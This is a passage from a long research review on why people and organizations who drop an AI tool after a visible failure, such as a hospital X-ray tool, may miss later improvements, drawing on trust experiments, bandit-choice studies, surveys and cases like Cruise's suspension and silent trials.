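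Neither experiment had a group that saw the results from both bags, so we don't know whether full feedback would have removed the belief that lasted.

### Distrust that lasts when people see every answer

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found that people can stay wary of a simulated AI system for a long time even when they get feedback on every answer. Each participant saw 60 questions, along with the AI's answers and its stated confidence. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then saw whether the AI had been right.

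The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. For some participants, however, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70–100% confidence, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. These participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw the run of confident errors. They also judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group.

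Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the length of the bad run.

| Confidently wrong answers in a row | Average bet soon after the bad run (up to question 40) | Average bet after question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
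| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

One wrong answer had no statistically significant effect on bets, although it may have had a small one. After five wrong answers, participants bet 1.2 cents less than the control group at first and 1.5 cents less after question 40. The gap had not begun to close, even though participants had learned whether at least 25 more answers were right.

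This counts against the idea that distrust lasts only because people stop seeing results. But the bets in this experiment don't directly measure distrust of the AI. Participants bet on their own judgment, so someone who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. Lower bets mean that people were less sure when to believe the AI. After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but they still bet less.

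Their caution may also have been a fair response to the answers they had seen. Outside the bad run, the AI never gave a wrong answer with more than 55% confidence. Given how Dhuliawala and colleagues generated the answers, about 26% of the ordinary questions should have had a right answer stated with at least 70% confidence. A typical participant would therefore have seen about three such answers in the first ten questions and then five confident errors, so only 3 of the 8 most confident answers would have been right. By question 60, about 14 of the 19 most confident answers, or 74%, would have been right. In the control group, all of the roughly 16 most confident answers would have been right.

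So a participant who gave every result the same weight would still have had reason to bet less at the end, and she could not know that the bad run wouldn't happen again. Caution did cost participants money, because the AI had gone back to normal. After the bad run, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

The errors also lowered bets on tasks where the AI had not made them. In another version, the AI answered mathematics and trivia questions but made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.9 cents on that kind and by 0.5 cents on the other. If an overseer's distrust spreads in this way, she may stop using a tool for tasks it has always done well, and so stop getting feedback on those too.

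None of this shows that distrust lasts for months. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might weaken distrust. Participants also had to keep looking at the AI's answers until the end, whereas the head of radiology could switch her tool off.

### When beliefs do not move

Full feedback can correct a belief only if people take it in. Everyone in the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues had full feedback. The AI was right 30% of the time in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in questions about images.

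*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the experiment's 7,200 trials. Participants reported exactly the same belief about the AI's accuracy as before after 67.3% of trials, and changed it by less than five percentage points after another 9.1%. Participants who gave the same answer throughout each task ended each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else.

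People revise their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes on average, partly because that average includes many reports that didn't change. When people did change a report, they changed it by about 95% as much as the rule prescribes. The 95% figure probably overstates how well people update, because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed their answer and didn't.

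A participant can learn from feedback without changing the estimate she reports if she rounds her answers. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, weights that belief as if it came from ten past cases, and rounds to the nearest five. If the AI is right, her belief rises to 81.8%, and she reports 80% again. If it is right a second time, her belief rises to 83.3%, and she reports 85%. But if it had been wrong the first time, her belief would have dropped to 72.7%, and she would have reported 75% immediately.

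A person who follows Bayes' rule exactly but rounds her ratings can appear, on the first trial, to ignore successes and react to failures. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their ratings less often after right answers than after wrong ones, even after accounting for how surprising each result was. Rounding could produce this pattern, and so could judging failures harshly. Experiments that ask people to rate a machine after every trial may therefore exaggerate how much more people respond to failures than to successes.

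The reanalysis also contains a result that favors the sampling account. Reported beliefs changed after 33% of the trials in which people answered for themselves and 30% of those in which they delegated to the AI. People seem to have paid about as much attention to the AI's results when they had not used it as when they had. They chose when to delegate, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that showing people the results of a system they have stopped using would be worthwhile.

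Even people who pay attention may regain trust slowly. Suppose someone who has seen the AI do badly at grammar starts the questions about images with a belief of 50%, again with the weight of ten past cases. The AI then gets nine of the ten questions right. Bayes' rule would raise her belief to 70%, but if she moves only half as far, she ends at 60%. She needs more feedback, but her slow recovery could be mistaken for distrust that feedback cannot correct.

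### The missing experiment

People can remain distrustful even when they see every result, and seeing only some results can be enough for a false belief to fade. It is still unknown whether no longer seeing how an AI system performs makes people distrust it for longer. None of these experiments can answer that, because none varied the feedback after people had given up on an AI system that failed. Biswas and colleagues gave everyone full feedback, while Dreyfuss and Raux gave everyone partial feedback in their delegation experiment. Comparing the two would reveal little because the tasks and AI systems were too different.

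Researchers need an experiment in which everyone uses the same AI tool and sees the same salient failure, such as a confident error on an easy case. Participants could then keep using the tool or do the task another way. The tool should be right 80% of the time and the alternative 70%, as in the five-use example, and enough tasks should remain that giving up the tool for good would be a mistake. Once a participant stopped using the tool, the researchers would randomly decide whether to show her its results on the cases she now handled without it, as in shadow running. She could return to the tool at any time.

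To see what the earlier formulas predict, suppose the first answer people see is wrong and the tool then gets 16 of the next 20 cases right.

| How people count errors | Estimate after the failure | Estimate after 20 more cases without the tool's results | Estimate after 20 more cases with the tool's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 66.7% | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| Twice | 57.1% | 57.1% | 64.5% |

If people count each error once, seeing the results raises their estimate above 70%, and they return to the tool. If they count each error twice, their estimate still rises, but not enough for them to return. A rise in trust among people who see the results would show that missing feedback matters, but it would not rule out harsh judgment. To measure harsh judgment, the researchers could tell some participants that the same answers, including the failure, came from a human colleague. If people count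 a machine's errors more heavily than a person's, fewer should return to the machine than to the colleague after seeing the same results.

The researchers should wait until a person has stopped using the tool before randomly choosing whether that person will see its later results, and they should not announce the choice in advance. People who know from the start that they will see the results either way have less reason to keep using the tool, since they lose no information by leaving. More of them might leave, and those who did would no longer be comparable with people who left without that assurance.

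Seeing the tool's results also reminds people that the tool exists. To separate the effect of the reminder from that of the information, the researchers could tell participants who don't see the results that the tool has processed each case, without revealing its answer.

Studies should also record what people do, as well as what they say they believe. Reported beliefs can stay the same while people learn, and people in the trust game handed over money despite expecting poor odds. The best single measure would be the share of people who go back to the tool, preferably over several weeks rather than seven minutes. A version in which the tool improves after people leave would also test whether they notice the change.

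Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If 50% of the people who see the tool's results go back to it, compared with 30% of those who don't, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Everyone in both groups must have stopped using the tool, so if only one participant in five stops after the failure, the researchers would have to recruit about 930. A milder failure would drive fewer people away and require even more recruits, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found no significant drop in bets after a single confident error.

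## Do people notice when an abandoned option improves?

In the improved-tool example, overseers who had stopped using the tool kept losing right answers after the update because none of them tried it again. In practice, people sometimes return to options they have abandoned, and anyone who checks now and then will lose much less. Psychologists use restless bandits to study how well people keep up with such changes. These are choice problems whose options get better or worse over time whether or not anyone is choosing them. The main experiments did not involve AI.

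### People who keep checking

In its simplest form, the hot stove effect predicts that people will leave a risky option after a few losses, miss its recovery and grow more cautious. Contrary to this prediction, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk in two experiments by Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), reported in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*.

Leaving the risky option still seemed to have some effect. Participants were more likely to choose it after winning with it than after losing, but they were least likely to choose it right after a safe choice. Some of this may reflect differences between people, because cautious participants make most of the safe choices.

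Biele and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people recall a few past occasions that resemble the present one and choose whatever worked best then. Someone who has just lost thinks of a few earlier times when she lost and tried again. If the option tends to recover quickly, most of those attempts will have gone well, so she will try again without working out the probabilities.

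Relying on so few memories can also bring people back by chance. Suppose that after a loss, an option wins on the next try 30% of the time, and that a person tries it again only if most of the occasions she recalls ended in a win. If she remembered every occasion, she would never go back. If she recalls three at random, at least two will be wins 22% of the time, and she will go back. With nine memories, this happens only 10% of the time. A forgetful person therefore retries the option unnecessarily more often, but is also more likely to discover an improvement.

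This habit would not help the head of radiology much. If she asks herself how well the tool detects collapsed lungs, she may recall only one case, which the tool missed.

In an experiment by Avrahami, Kareev and Fiedler (2017), 427 people each made 160 choices between two buttons. Pressing one button won 9 points or lost 3, and pressing the other won 7 or lost 1. The chances of winning changed without notice, four or eight times per session on average. For 190 participants, one button was worth more than the other at any given time, and each change swapped their values.

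People with partial feedback earned about as much as people with full feedback. They switched buttons in 35% of rounds, compared with 31% for the full-feedback group, a difference that could be due to chance. At that rate, someone who leaves a button returns to it after about three rounds on average. People also reacted quickly to swaps. Before they could have noticed a swap, 45.0% chose the button that had just become the better one, and one round later 49.3% did.

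Partial feedback therefore did little harm, but this is not very reassuring because neither group did well. In the version with the larger difference, the better button was worth 4.2 points per press and the worse one 1.8. Participants averaged 3.16 points, compared with 3 for pressing at random, so they must have chosen the better button only about 57% of the time.

A participant could also have benefited from a swap without noticing that the other button had improved, because the button she was using had just become worse and its disappointing results would have pushed her toward the other one. When an update improves an X-ray tool, the doctors do not become worse at reading films, so the hospital has no similar push to return to the tool.

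Participants with partial feedback seem to have compared their latest result with the last one they saw from the other button. They were much less likely to switch if their current button had just won and the other had lost when they last tried it. The head of radiology is in this position as long as her doctors do well, because the last thing she remembers about the tool is the collapsed lung.

### When only the abandoned option improves

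In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) used a task closer to the hospital's situation because one option never changed. Each of 525 people made 100 choices between a safe button that always gave 250 points and a risky one that gave either 500 or nothing. For some participants, the chance of getting 500 points rose by one percentage point per choice, from 1% to 100%. For others, it fell from 100% at the same rate or stayed at 50%.

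The better choice changed halfway through, to the risky button if that button was improving and to the safe button if the risky one was declining. The table gives the share of second-half choices that went to the better button.

| Risky button | Partial feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | 44% | 52% |
| Declining | 67% | 64% |

People were slower to take up an option that had improved than to leave one that had declined. When the risky button was improving, participants began choosing it more than half the time only after the 75th choice, when it was worth an average of 375 points per press. At the same stage of the declining version, participants chose the better button more than 75% of the time. Someone who stuck with the safe button throughout the second half of the improving version would have given up about 128 points per choice.

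Missing feedback explains part of the gap between the two versions, which was 23 percentage points with partial feedback and 12 with full feedback. If people had been slow only because they could not see the improvement, full feedback should have closed the gap.

Noticing the change did not always lead people to choose the better button, either. After the game, Konstantinidis and colleagues asked participants whether one button had been better at one point and worse at another. People who had noticed the change made better choices than those who had not. But among those who had noticed, people whose risky button had improved still chose the better button less often than people whose risky button had declined.

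A reluctance to give up a sure payment may explain the rest of the gap. In an earlier study by McCormick and colleagues, the unchanging button was also risky, paying 500 points or nothing with equal probability. Konstantinidis and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found no significant difference between improvement and decline with either kind of feedback. They suggest this could also be because two buttons with identical payoffs are harder to tell apart.

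A hospital that has relied on doctors for decades may treat their results as certain, even though they aren't. If so, it will need more evidence to bring back an AI tool than it needed to switch it off, even if it can see every result.

When the risky button's chances stayed at 50%, so that both buttons were worth the same, people with partial feedback chose it 38% of the time and people with full feedback 44%. In the experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, the figures for the riskier button were 46% and 53%. Partial feedback seems to make people somewhat more cautious, as the hot stove effect predicts. But people with full feedback could also see every large win they had missed, which may have drawn them to the riskier button.

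Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted three learning models to each participant's choices. In all three, the people who adapted best gave the most weight to recent results. An overseer who stopped using a tool a year ago has no recent results from it to weigh.

### People who do not expect a change

People who do not know that options can change may misread the evidence even while looking at it. In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011), participants made about 500 choices among six options whose chances of winning and losing sometimes jumped. Participants' questionnaire answers indicated that they had detected changes when the researchers told them beforehand to expect jumps, but only 8 of 75 questionnaires indicated that the participant had noticed any instability when the researchers did not mention them.

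One participant who did not know about the jumps stuck with an option that had been doing well even after it gave several bad results in a row, in an attempt "to be rational." An overseer could make the opposite mistake and dismiss several good results from a tool she thinks is bad.

The experiment also suggests that people avoid options they are unsure about. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts compared how well different models fitted the choices of 62 people who knew about the jumps. For 90% of them, a model that penalized options with uncertain chances fitted better than a model without this penalty. A model that gave such options a bonus, as if people valued learning about them, fitted worse.

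After someone stops using an AI system, trying it again becomes more worthwhile as time passes, but their growing uncertainty about the system may make them less willing to do so.

Most people probably know that AI companies release new models, but they may not connect those releases with the tool that failed them, especially if it keeps the same name.

### Trying an AI system again

Going back to an option is easy and costs almost nothing in these experiments. Both buttons stay on the screen, and one click gives an immediate result. In the experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, pressing the worse button once cost a participant at most 2.4 points on average, or about two US cents.

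To use the software again, a hospital that has cancelled its contract might have to negotiate a new one, reconnect the software to its systems and persuade its doctors to cooperate. If the hospital reconsiders the software once a year and an update can arrive at any time, the update will go unexamined for six months on average.

The hospital would also need far more than one result. The X-ray tool sorted 93 of every 100 films correctly before the update and 98 after it, so either version would probably get a single test film right. If the hospital tested the tool on 110 films and started using it again only if it got no more than three wrong, the improved version would pass 82% of the time and the old version about 5% of the time. Someone would also have to determine the correct answer for each film.

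Trying a free chatbot again is much cheaper, so the button experiments may be a better guide to what chatbot users do. But a returning user may not be testing the improved system. In April 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people realized. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Someone who tried ChatGPT again by voice could have concluded that AI had hardly improved in two years.

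Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who saw a growing gap in how well people understood what AI could do. Karpathy thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let that experience shape their views too much. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the kind of outdated belief that the sampling account predicts.

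Even regular users of a system can find it time-consuming to retry it on a task they stopped using it for. Fortune (2026) quotes Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana who uses ChatGPT to help her write diplomatic letters and emails. She has also tried AI for legal research, but finds that it makes things up. She could ask a chatbot another legal question in a minute, but checking whether the cases in its answer exist would take longer.

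### Evidence on people who have left AI

People can notice that an AI system has improved if they keep seeing its output. In an experiment in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants rated how much a system had changed between the first round and the last. Compared with participants who had seen its accuracy stay the same, those who had seen it rise rated the change 1.4 standard deviations more positively, and those who had seen it fall rated the change 0.5 standard deviations less positively. Improvement was therefore at least as easy to notice as decline, but every participant had kept looking at the system's output.

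In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the further a result was from what participants expected, the more likely they were to change their stated belief about the AI. This is another reason to think that a retrial could change minds, since a success would surprise someone who expects the tool to fail.

Surveys reveal little about what people believe after they stop using an AI system. According to Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 51% of American adults said in February 2026 that they never use chatbots. Of these, 76% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason, and 67% thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. Pew did not separate former users from people who had never tried a chatbot, so these figures don't show how many were disappointed former users.

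Even the label "non-user" can be misleading. In a survey by the company Inflection AI, about one in ten of the non-users mentioned that they used chatbots now and then but hadn't in the past week.

Other surveys measure how total use has changed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who use AI for personal purposes rose from 45% in late 2024 to 68%. The increase would be the same if 23 in every 100 people had started and nobody had stopped, or if 15, a third of the original users, had stopped and 38 others had started.

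A survey of 1,008 people covered in TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* found that heavy daily use had fallen by 31% in a year. People's reasons for avoiding AI included privacy, a preference for human contact and fear of becoming dependent on it. A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily bring these people back, even if they heard it had improved.

Some evidence suggests that people return to AI tools they stopped paying for. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, which uses credit card data, found that 74% of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after three quarters, compared with 20–40% for most AI tools. It also reports that the average share of ChatGPT customers still paying eventually starts to rise. If 74 of 100 people who subscribed together are paying in one quarter and 76 are paying later, at least two who had cancelled must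 have come back.

But people who cancel a subscription may keep using the free version and so still see how ChatGPT performs. Card records also don't show why people cancelled or came back.

Nick Turley, who was head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, described the same pattern in an interview summarized by Stellar Moments. He said some users who leave come back months later because people need time to discover everything ChatGPT can do for them. That explains why current users might use it more, but not why former users return, since they aren't discovering new uses while they're away from it. They may have heard about an improvement, seen a friend use it or started a job that requires it.

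Company statistics can also hide how long people stay away. In an analysis of how long people keep using particular AI models, the investment firm a16z counted users as retained if they came back in any later month. Someone who used a model in January and not again until June counts as retained, although she would have missed any improvement for months.

Research on why people stop using AI mostly does not follow them afterward. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) distinguishes people who give up a technology from those who never adopted it, which Pew's figures do not. But its definition of giving up also includes intending to stop or using the technology less. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) measures teachers' intention to stop, so it does not show whether they later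 stopped or came back.

*From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed software developers at an Italian company twice, six months apart. Twenty-seven developers, all of whom had used generative AI, answered the first survey, and 17 answered the second. The paper suggests that the number fell probably because people were tired of surveys. Some may have lost interest in AI, but the answers were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individuals from one survey to the next.

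None of these surveys, spending records or studies follows people after they leave an AI system, so they can't show whether former users know about improvements, how long they stay away or what brings them back. In May 2025, the technology analyst Evans left open in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* whether people who had "looked once six months ago" would become daily users, and the later evidence does not settle the question.

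AI companies could partly answer this question from their own records. If former users return mostly in the weeks after a major release, news of the improvement probably brings many of them back. If they return at a steady rate, other reasons are more likely, such as a new job or a new task. But records of people who return can't be used to learn what the others believe, so researchers would have to ask former users how well they think the current version does a particular task, and then test it on that task.

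## How organizations respond to a visible AI failure

When a hospital cancels an X-ray tool, the head of radiology decides for all the doctors. They can't try the tool again whenever they like, as someone who has given up on ChatGPT can. The head of radiology also has more evidence than any one doctor would, because together the doctors use the tool on many more films in two weeks than one could alone.

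### One decision for everyone

In the five-use example, 28% of the overseers, each deciding alone, stopped using the better tool. Suppose 12 of them work for one hospital, which pools the five answers each one gets and decides only when it has all 60. If the hospital starts with the same belief as the overseers did, it will give up the tool only if at least 19 of the 60 answers are wrong, which happens 2% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from waiting, because only 6% of single overseers would have given up the tool if they had waited for all five answers.

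An organization that counts its results will therefore make this mistake less often, but the mistake is harder to undo. If 12 people decide separately, three or four of them stop using the system on average, and the chance that all 12 stop is about one in four million. Those who keep using it will notice an update and can tell the others, but if the whole hospital stops, none of its doctors will notice the update.

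Many organizations probably don't pool their users' results. Suppose a tool makes one serious error in every 2,000 films, and each of 40 doctors has used it on 100 films. Each doctor has a 5% chance of having encountered a serious error, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of them has. A large hospital that switches a tool off for everyone after a single report will soon give up almost any tool, even one that makes fewer serious errors than its doctors do.

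The people who decide may also see little of the tool's output. The head of radiology reads films herself, but the hospital's lawyers and purchasing office do not. They will probably hear about the collapsed lung, because somebody has to report it, but nobody files an incident report when the tool sorts a film correctly.

### The cost of going back

A retrial takes more work for an organization than for a single user, but an organization may also gain more from it. Suppose a retrial would take a hospital 300 hours of staff time, and a fixed tool would save 5 minutes per film. A hospital with 20,000 films a year would save 1,667 hours in the first year, so the retrial is worth running if the chance that the tool has been fixed is at least 18%. A hospital with 2,000 films a year would save only 167 hours, so it would not recover the 300 hours within a year even if it were certain that the tool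 had been fixed.

Twenty small hospitals could run one trial together, each spending 15 hours on it, which would be worthwhile if the chance of a fix were at least 9%. This works only if the result holds for each hospital's patients and scanners. Each hospital also has a reason to wait for another to run the trial and publish the result.

Staff turnover can make it even harder to return to the tool. The technician who connected the software may have left, along with the people who remember why the hospital dropped it. Their successors inherit a rule against the tool without knowing what would have to change before they could lift it. A contract or written ban can therefore stay in force after people no longer hold the belief that led to it, which does not happen when a person simply stops opening an app.

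### Failures without a count of successes

An organization that no longer uses a system can still hear about it from others, but those reports are seldom a fair sample. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites a count of more than 370 press-reported incidents involving AI and algorithms over three years, 140 of them in government. Such a count doesn't show how often these systems fail, because it leaves out the times they worked. Ten reported errors are a failure rate of 1% if people used a system 1,000 times, but 0.001% if they used it a million times.

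Reviews can give a good product a bad reputation, even though they include praise as well as complaints. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* analyzed more than 80 million online ratings, which were not specifically about AI. Items with high average ratings tended to attract more new ratings than items with low ones. In computer simulations, this difference was enough to make average ratings too low.

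Suppose half of the hospitals that buy an AI tool would give it five stars and the other half one star, so its true average is three. If the first hospital gives it five stars, ten more buy it, and their reviews bring the average down to about 3.2. If the first hospital gives it one star, no others buy it, and its rating stays at one. These outcomes are equally likely, so the tool's expected rating is about 2.1 stars, even though every hospital reviewed it honestly.

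According to a summary of the talk *How endogenous crowd formation undermines the wisdom-of-the-crowd*, the bias is especially strong for items that few people have evaluated. Specialized AI tools for hospitals are probably among them, since each tool may have only a few dozen customers.

Denrell and Le Mens (2007), in *Interdependent Sampling and Social Influence*, proposed that other people can shape someone's attitudes just by affecting what that person encounters. For example, a doctor who distrusts an AI tool may see it work well because a colleague uses it in the same room. This can change her mind even if she has no desire to agree with her colleague.

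A whole group can stay wrong about an option when its members stop trying it. Denrell and Le Mens (2016) modeled people who are more likely to try popular options than unpopular ones. A strong majority in favor of one option usually emerges. If most people come to dislike an option by chance, they are unlikely to try it again, so their opinions of it don't change. Hospitals that copy each other's purchases could settle on rejecting a good tool in this way, although Denrell and Le Mens did not test their general model on AI.

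Learning from other organizations helps most when some of them keep using the system regardless of its reputation. If a hundred hospitals drop a tool after the same news story, a hospital that asks the other 99 about it will hear only old opinions.

### When one system's failure counts against another

An organization may also react to the failure of a system it never used. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a real news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care allowance had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

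The table gives average ratings from this study and two others about benefits. The last row has no separate figure for a person because the researchers compared it with the row above.

| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| The Arkansas story | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| A story about wrong unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same story, with a note that different states' systems or staff have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
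| A story about wrong disability benefits | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| The same story, but in the other state a person makes the final decision with an algorithm's help | 4.30 | |

People working or trained in technology showed much the same gap as the public. In another study, scores on a quiz about AI and algorithms made no difference to the gap. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all alike, and participants did rate algorithms as more similar to each other than people are.

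The two remedies in the table are less impressive than they look. The note came close to stating that a failure in one state does not predict a failure in another. Readers who expected a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes had good reason to expect fewer wrong decisions, even if they thought no better of the algorithm.

Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the ratings do not show how much the failure itself lowered anyone's opinion. Some readers may have already expected algorithms to do worse. This is less of a problem in the unemployment and disability studies, where everyone was told that 35–40% of such calculations are wrong on average.

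Spillover can be reasonable even between products with different names, because many run on models from the same few companies and may share a weakness. Longoni and colleagues point out, however, that American government agencies buy systems from various contractors or build their own, so the systems in the study were unlikely to be similar.

The reaction can also keep people from learning that a system works. In another study, parents and pregnant women read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated aid for poor families in Michigan. Those who read about an algorithm rated themselves about one point less likely, on a seven-point scale, to apply for the aid if their own state used one. People who don't apply won't find out whether their own state's algorithm would have calculated their aid correctly.

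Most later experiments also find spillover. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized an AI's errors more broadly than a human's. It attributes the difference to a belief that AI is inflexible and does not learn from errors, rather than to a belief that all AI systems are alike. Biswas and colleagues cite Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, for the finding that one algorithm's poor performance makes people less willing to use unrelated ones.

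The comparison with humans is less consistent for misconduct than for mistakes. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave participants a story about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with about 720 people, the story lowered moral judgments of all chatbot assistants when the assistant was a chatbot, and of all human assistants when it was a human. The two effects did not differ significantly. In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged AIs or humans in general. The story lowered judgments of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

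In a study described by Dolan (2024) in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored groups of four simulated drones. When one drone made errors, the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly, although earlier laboratory research had suggested it would. Giving the drones different names and describing them as having different abilities made no detectable difference.

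The experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could have missed a moderate drop in trust. But the pilots could watch each drone's behavior, while people who read the news stories in Longoni and colleagues' study knew nothing about the second algorithm except that it was an algorithm. People may generalize from one system to another mainly when they have little other information. If so, spillover should reduce trust most in systems that an organization has not tried or has stopped using, and least in those its staff use every day.

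### What executives bring from earlier jobs

Some evidence that bad experiences affect real organizations comes from corporate finance, not AI. *Looking in the Rearview Mirror* (Dittmar and Duchin, 2016) traced the careers of more than 9,000 managers and found that firms whose chief executives had experienced financial distress at work carried less debt, held more cash and invested less than other firms.

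According to Goyal's (2016) summary of the paper, about 24% of the chief executives had worked for an employer in financial difficulty. The firms they later ran had 7–13% less debt and 5–12% more cash than firms run by other executives, and spent 5–10% less on things like buildings and equipment. Good past experiences had hardly any effect.

A cautious executive might end up at a firm that was already cautious. To reduce this problem, Dittmar and Duchin used executives' experiences at other firms and in jobs below chief executive, as well as changes of chief executive that the firm's own situation had not caused. The effects were stronger when the distress was recent and when the firm was poorly governed, which suggests a board that questions its chief executive can limit these effects.

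These results fit the hot stove effect, because an executive who avoids debt will not find out how well her new firm could have managed it. They also fit the harsh-judgment account, since bad experiences mattered much more than good ones. Or the executives may have learned something true about debt that others had not. Dittmar and Duchin did not measure what executives believed or could observe, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

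They also did not study whether executives adopt, abandon or return to any technology. Their results make it plausible that a head of radiology who moves to another hospital will take her distrust of X-ray tools with her. An important difference is that an AI tool, unlike a firm's debt, can become safer when its vendor releases an update.

### Suspended systems

An organization can keep learning about a system after suspending it, as two real cases illustrate. The cases are too few and too different from each other to show what usually happens.

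On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It judged the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety, so the case damaged trust in the company's honesty as well as in its software.

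The department left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so the company could have continued collecting evidence on California's roads. Cruise went further than the regulator required and halted its driverless cars across the United States, then later its supervised ones. It continued to test its software in simulations and on closed courses.

Cruise began testing its cars again on public roads in Phoenix in the spring of 2024, first with people driving them and then with the cars driving themselves under supervision. Its driverless taxi service never resumed. In December 2024, Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service, citing commercial reasons, namely the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept carrying passengers in driverless taxis in San Francisco after Cruise's failure.

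An AI tool can get worse, and perhaps better again, without any change to its software. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a widely used tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues explained in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and the tool was producing false alarms. Such tools calculate a risk score from patients' electronic records, so a hospital that keeps those records can later work out which patients would have set off an alarm and check whether they had sepsis. The hospital could therefore find out whether the tool had become useful again without showing its nurses any alarms.

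An AI developer may cancel a release after its own tests show that the new model does not reliably behave as intended. Because the developer owns both the model and the tests, its researchers can still run the model, look for the cause and give the next version the same tests. A hospital that has cancelled its contract with an AI vendor, by contrast, has to rely on what the vendor tells it.

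## Ways to keep observing a system that is no longer used

An overseer who stops acting on an AI tool's answers can still monitor it by leaving it running in the background, retesting it from time to time, reading other users' test results, or asking the vendor to show what an update changed. Most research on these methods involves people who had not given up on the system, so it shows more about what the methods can detect than about whether they lead people to use the system again.

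### Shadow running

Shadow running means letting a system produce outputs that people record and score but do not act on. In the X-ray example, the doctors would read every film while the tool sorted the same films, and somebody would compare the answers later. Hospitals call this a silent trial and usually run one before adopting a tool, not after dropping it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, researchers in Toronto recorded the model's predictions for new patients. The doctors treating those patients could not see the predictions.

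The table's second column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. It ranges from 0.50 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
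| The same kidneys, after a fix to the images | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, with a retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them restored most of the model's accuracy.

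Doctors who had relied on this model in August 2020 would have had good reason to stop using it, and they could not have learned from its answers alone that saving the images differently would fix it. The researchers could find the fault because they had kept the images and the predictions. They then tested the repaired model on new patients, which matters because they had used the first 523 kidneys to work out the repair.

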